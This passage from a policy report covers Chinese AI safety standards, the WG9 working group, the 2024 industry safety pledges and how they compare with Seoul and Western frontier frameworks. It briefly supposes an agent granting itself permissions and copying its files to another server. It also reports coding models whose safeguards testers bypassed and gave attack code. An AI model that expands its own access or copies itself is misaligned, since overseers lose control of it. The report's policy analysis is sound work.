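Under the guidelines, a company should also prepare for incidents by having a response team, holding drills and monitoring its models automatically. When an incident occurs, the company should classify it, contain the damage (by suspending the service or retraining the model, for example) and notify regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards it should review what happened and update its plans.

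Concordia AI thought the guidelines would build skills and reporting channels that could later be useful for frontier risks, but it found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and nothing on other dangerous misuse or loss of control. In one of those references, TC260 lists AI sharing hacking techniques as an example of harmful content.

If an agent gave itself new permissions and copied its files to another server without any attacker involved, the company could perhaps report this as a data leak, but none of the three types really describes it. TC260 was aware of the problem, because only a week earlier it had made preventing loss of control a principle of the Governance Framework.

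### WG9 and the work on agents

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group for AI safety. A special group on emerging technologies had handled most of this work alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports that TC260 was recruiting member organisations at the time.

Concordia AI listed the leadership in issue #26. Three of the four vice-chairs under Zhou Bowen come from cybersecurity or police bodies: the national cybersecurity emergency response team CNCERT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and CNITSEC. The fourth is CAICT's Wei Kai. CNCERT's Zhang Zhen is also the first-named drafter of the annotation standard, which provides some continuity with the older standards.

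WG9 first met on 31 March, during a TC260 standards week in Zhuhai. The agenda published by SESEC (2026) lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of CAC, among the opening speakers. At the group's meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

The priorities that TC260 published four days later are more practical. They cover human-like chatbots, agent safety, guardrails, data and personal information protection, security grading for AI applications, and assessments of companies' security capabilities. Agent safety and guardrails are the most clearly connected to frontier risks, but neither biological misuse nor loss of control is listed by name.

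Agents were urgent because OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread quickly in China in early 2026 and prompted warnings from several government bodies. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw safely. Its long report on agents followed in the spring. According to Concordia AI's summary, the report identifies 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, and proposes eight new standards. Six of these are priorities for the next one to two years, starting with a basic security framework.

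Most of the report is about practical problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI saw "some concern about loss of human control" in the proposals to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene. "Some" is appropriate because a company would also want these controls for ordinary errors, such as an agent repeatedly deleting the wrong files.

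WG9 met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards.

### Which planned standards exist by late 2026

When TC260 published its map in January 2025, cyberattack misuse was the only frontier risk for which it had approved standards. In April 2026, standards for guardrails, agent safety and grading AI applications were still priorities for drafting. SESEC reported that TC260 had been looking for experts for the grading standard since version 2.0 of the Governance Framework introduced five levels of risk. Concordia AI mentioned no finished standard on loss of control or alignment in its spring 2026 coverage, and announced none in its headlines up to the end of October.

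The same is true of a revised Standards System. In April, Concordia AI noted that TC260 had not yet updated the Standards System to match version 2.0 of the Framework, and thought the update might be one of WG9's first tasks. Concordia AI's headlines from May to October include version 3.0 of the Framework but no new Standards System. Headlines leave out a lot, so TC260 could have released a draft without much attention. If it has not, the plan for turning the Framework into standards is now two versions behind.

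A planned mandatory standard on AI agents could go further than anything on the map. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice to government departments and standards committees, orders work on 29 mandatory national standards, the first of which is listed as "Basic safety requirements for agent applications". A mandatory standard would bind companies directly, without depending on registration. It is unclear from the title whether the requirements will cover agents that escape human control or only matters such as permissions and data leaks.

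## The December 2024 company commitments and the comparison with Western frameworks

Companies can also make their own promises about risks that TC260's standards leave out. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments, which the think tank CAICT drafted and published through the industry alliance AIIA. In issue #19, Concordia AI called them the "strongest collective position yet on AI safety by Chinese industry".

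### What the companies promised

The signatories include most of China's leading developers. An English copy of the text, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists them by legal name. Under their usual names, they are:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine)
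- **Language model start-ups:** DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI
- **Older AI companies:** iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- **Telecoms and security companies:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and 360

Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, is the most obvious absentee.

Each company made six pledges:

1. **Safety teams.** Put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks from development to deployment. Set "realistic" risk baselines and take suitable precautions with open-source models.
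2. **Testing.** Have experts red-team each model (try to make it misbehave) before releasing or updating it.
3. **Data security.** Watch for poisoned training data, encrypt business data and control who can see it.
4. **Infrastructure security.** Test software and hardware for weaknesses and prepare for incidents.
5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks.
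6. **Frontier safety research.** Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

None of the pledges mentions weapons. For large models, the companies promised to focus on general abilities such as reasoning, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could therefore fulfill its pledges by thoroughly testing its model in these areas, including whether it gives sound medical advice, without ever asking it about pathogens.

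There is no penalty for breaking the pledges and no outside inspection. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but no specific party is responsible for it. Concordia AI also pointed out in its 2024 review that the pledges had no timelines.

According to Concordia AI, CAICT soon asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are frontier safety frameworks and go well beyond what the 17 companies had promised.

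### What a threshold adds to a test

OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons is a good example. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes it in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, even if it has no plans to release the model.

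Suppose a company bound only by the Chinese pledges finds that its new model gives novices this kind of help. It has kept its promise to test. It has also promised to have a process for dealing with risks, but it can wait until it sees the result, perhaps a week before the planned launch, to decide whether this risk matters and how much protection is enough. OpenAI also has room for judgment, since "sufficiently" is vague. But it has announced in advance which finding should delay a release, so outsiders can tell when it should have to justify releasing a model.

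The "risk baselines" in the first Chinese pledge could serve the same purpose if companies defined them by dangerous capabilities and published them, but the companies did not promise to do either.

### The comparison with the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Issue #19 compares the Chinese pledges with these Seoul commitments briefly. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, goes into more detail. The main points are:

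| Subject | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming before release, mainly for reliability and general safety | Red-teaming for severe threats |
| Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | Disclosure of abilities, limits and risks |
| Research | Research on new applications, with public findings | Basic research on the risks of large models |
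| Thresholds | "Risk baselines" that each company sets for itself | Red lines for severe risks, and planned responses if a model crosses them |
| Data and infrastructure | Two detailed pledges | Less detail |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific pledge |
| Deadline | None in the text | Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025 |

Concordia AI concluded that the two documents share requirements on transparency and safety research, but that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. Singer went further, arguing that the similar promises and "sometimes identical language" gave good reason to think that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. Singer also noted that China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 just before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration, and suggested that a domestic pledge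 might prepare the way for an international one.

The Seoul commitments probably influenced the drafters, especially since CAICT later cited two American frameworks. But Singer overstated the similarity in testing by writing that both groups of companies promised red-teaming to identify severe threats, because the Chinese companies' red-teaming pledge doesn't mention severe threats. Singer also acknowledged that the Seoul commitments are "fundamentally focused" on red lines, and suggested that such limits may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy. Concordia AI's more cautious description seems better, since the two sets of pledges differ on the main purpose of the Seoul commitments.

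### Which Chinese companies signed Seoul

Concordia AI named one Chinese signatory in its 2024 review and counted three in issue #19. The numbers are compatible because two Chinese companies joined later. Zhipu AI signed at the summit in May 2024, and METR notes that four more companies later joined the original 16. Two of those four were 01.AI and MiniMax, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists among the signatories. Both companies had joined by spring 2025, when issue #19 came out. On 28 January 2025, Singer still treated every Chinese company except Zhipu AI as new to such promises, so 01.AI and MiniMax may have joined after that date, or Singer may have counted only the founding signatories.

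All three companies also endorsed the Chinese commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek endorsed only the Chinese ones. Singer had hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit, but there was no rush to do so. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry, counts 20 Seoul signatories in September 2025, the same as METR's total.

The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments have not published the frameworks they promised. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of them had fulfilled their commitments, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". Stelling and colleagues name six signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The others are Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

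Elmgren and colleagues also noted that DeepSeek was absent from a "second round" of the Chinese commitments in July 2025. This is weaker evidence of a retreat than it seems, because the revised text has no list of company signatories. The text, which Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) reproduces in Chinese and English, presents members of a research network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as its initiators. DeepSeek remained a signatory of the original pledges.

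### How good the Western frameworks are

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. By METR's count, nine of the 12 frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Stelling and colleagues, then at the organisation SaferAI, graded the same companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%, the lowest. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

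The benchmark is deliberately demanding, as aviation has had decades to develop its methods and AI companies have had only a few years. The scores also don't measure what companies do in private. But some of the weaknesses are in the same areas where the Chinese pledges look thin. Hardly any company committed to looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

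A company can also change its thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The published draft did not stop that release, but it let outsiders notice the change, which is an advantage over an unpublished baseline.

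Outsiders cannot easily tell even whether companies follow their frameworks. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published frameworks, but marks the extent of implementation as unclear for two of the five.

### The Chinese objection

Some people in Chinese companies think foreigners misjudge their system. Issue #24 recommends a November 2025 article by Vincent Chow about researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba who endorsed China's "misunderstood" regulatory framework. Concordia AI also summarised a related point from CAICT, that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

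The objection is partly valid. A ranking of published frameworks gives a Chinese company no credit for the tests it must pass before registering a public chatbot, and American companies have no equivalent procedure. But good results in those tests provide little information about frontier risks. The objection is also weaker for Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax, because they promised a framework when they chose to sign the Seoul commitments.

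### The nearest Chinese counterpart

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), it covers the whole process from identifying risks and setting thresholds to mitigation and governance. The framework sets "early warning indicators" and, beyond them, red lines for each type of risk. Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested a similar system of yellow and red lines a year earlier.

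The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication and collusion. This list is longer than that of OpenAI, which tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The two organisations also tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed the indicators or red lines. Elmgren and colleagues called this a significant step forward for risk evaluation in China and noted that the laboratory had used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software.

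Concordia AI said that the framework it had co-written with Shanghai AI Lab resembled those of companies elsewhere. The comparison is fair for the contents, but when OpenAI sets a threshold, it makes a promise about its own releases, whereas DeepSeek or Alibaba can ignore the guidelines in this framework.

Concordia AI has continued to measure the risks itself, and launched a second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026. The next month it reported that several models had crossed a "key threshold", but this warning, too, does not oblige developers to do anything.

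### What followed the pledges

The clearest result of the Chinese commitments is a set of company disclosures. CAICT reports that in July 2025, 18 companies described 43 practices on a website it runs with AIIA. The disclosures covered subjects including safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. By then Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had joined the original 17 signatories, so four of the 22 had disclosed nothing. The newcomers make phones and network equipment or sell cybersecurity, so they add little to the coverage of frontier developers.

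CAICT had asked for this information, so it is reasonable to credit the pledges for the disclosures. But Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic", with little insight into any one company's practices.

CAICT's January 2026 report uses Alibaba as its example of how a company can set safety baselines. Alibaba's list covers personal information, content safety, model security and intellectual property. For criteria on frontier risks, the report uses OpenAI's policy, perhaps because no Chinese company had published anything comparable. It incorrectly includes persuasion among the risks in that policy, which is not one of the three areas METR lists for the current version.

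The July 2025 revision was a smaller step. The first five pledges stayed the same, and a new seventh pledge covers international cooperation and public education. The sixth now includes preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI saw slightly more focus on frontier safety, but regretted that the text did not define these risks and no longer mentioned agents and robots. The revised text on Secrss also omits the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the original pledges came to addressing loss of control. The revision therefore covers misuse better but loss of control less well.

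#### Tests of coding models

In November 2025, CAICT published risk ratings for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three companies that had signed the pledges. Concordia AI reports that CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

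These results are specific and unflattering, but the pledges probably did not lead to the tests, because CAICT and AIIA had launched their safety benchmark in April 2024, eight months before the companies signed. The ratings also could do little to prevent harm because the models were already available to download. CAICT gave its "high" ratings after models were released, while OpenAI's "High" threshold is supposed to delay release.

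CAICT's priorities also differ from those of the American frameworks. In the same November report, it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk severe but unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI was surprised that the report left out biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about these risks in July. CAICT's expanded benchmark of February 2026 does include dangerous misuse, but the first results that year covered agents running on users' own devices. Concordia AI reports that many of these systems had trouble refusing unsafe tasks.

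#### The agent commitments and GLM-5.3

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents. Concordia AI mentioned them in a single sentence of issue #26, without naming the companies or describing the terms. The commitments look like a direct successor to the 2024 pledges because AIIA led the effort. But AIIA and CAICT had already held workshops on agent safety in late 2024, so the subject would probably have come up without those pledges. The government warnings about OpenClaw cannot explain the commitments, because they came in mid-March, after the companies had signed.

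The link is even less certain for GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai. Concordia AI covered its "staged model release" in Brief #28, on 10 September 2026. In a staged release, a developer opens access in steps, which can give it time to find dangerous abilities before anyone downloads the weights. That would fit the pledge to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Z.ai had signed both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu AI.

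However, the release came more than a year and a half after the Chinese pledges, which do not mention staged releases. Other possible explanations are commercial reasons, the example of other developers, and pressure from CAC, whose warnings about frontier risks appear in the same brief. It would be easier to tell whether a test result led Z.ai to hold back if the company had published a framework with thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues had found none.
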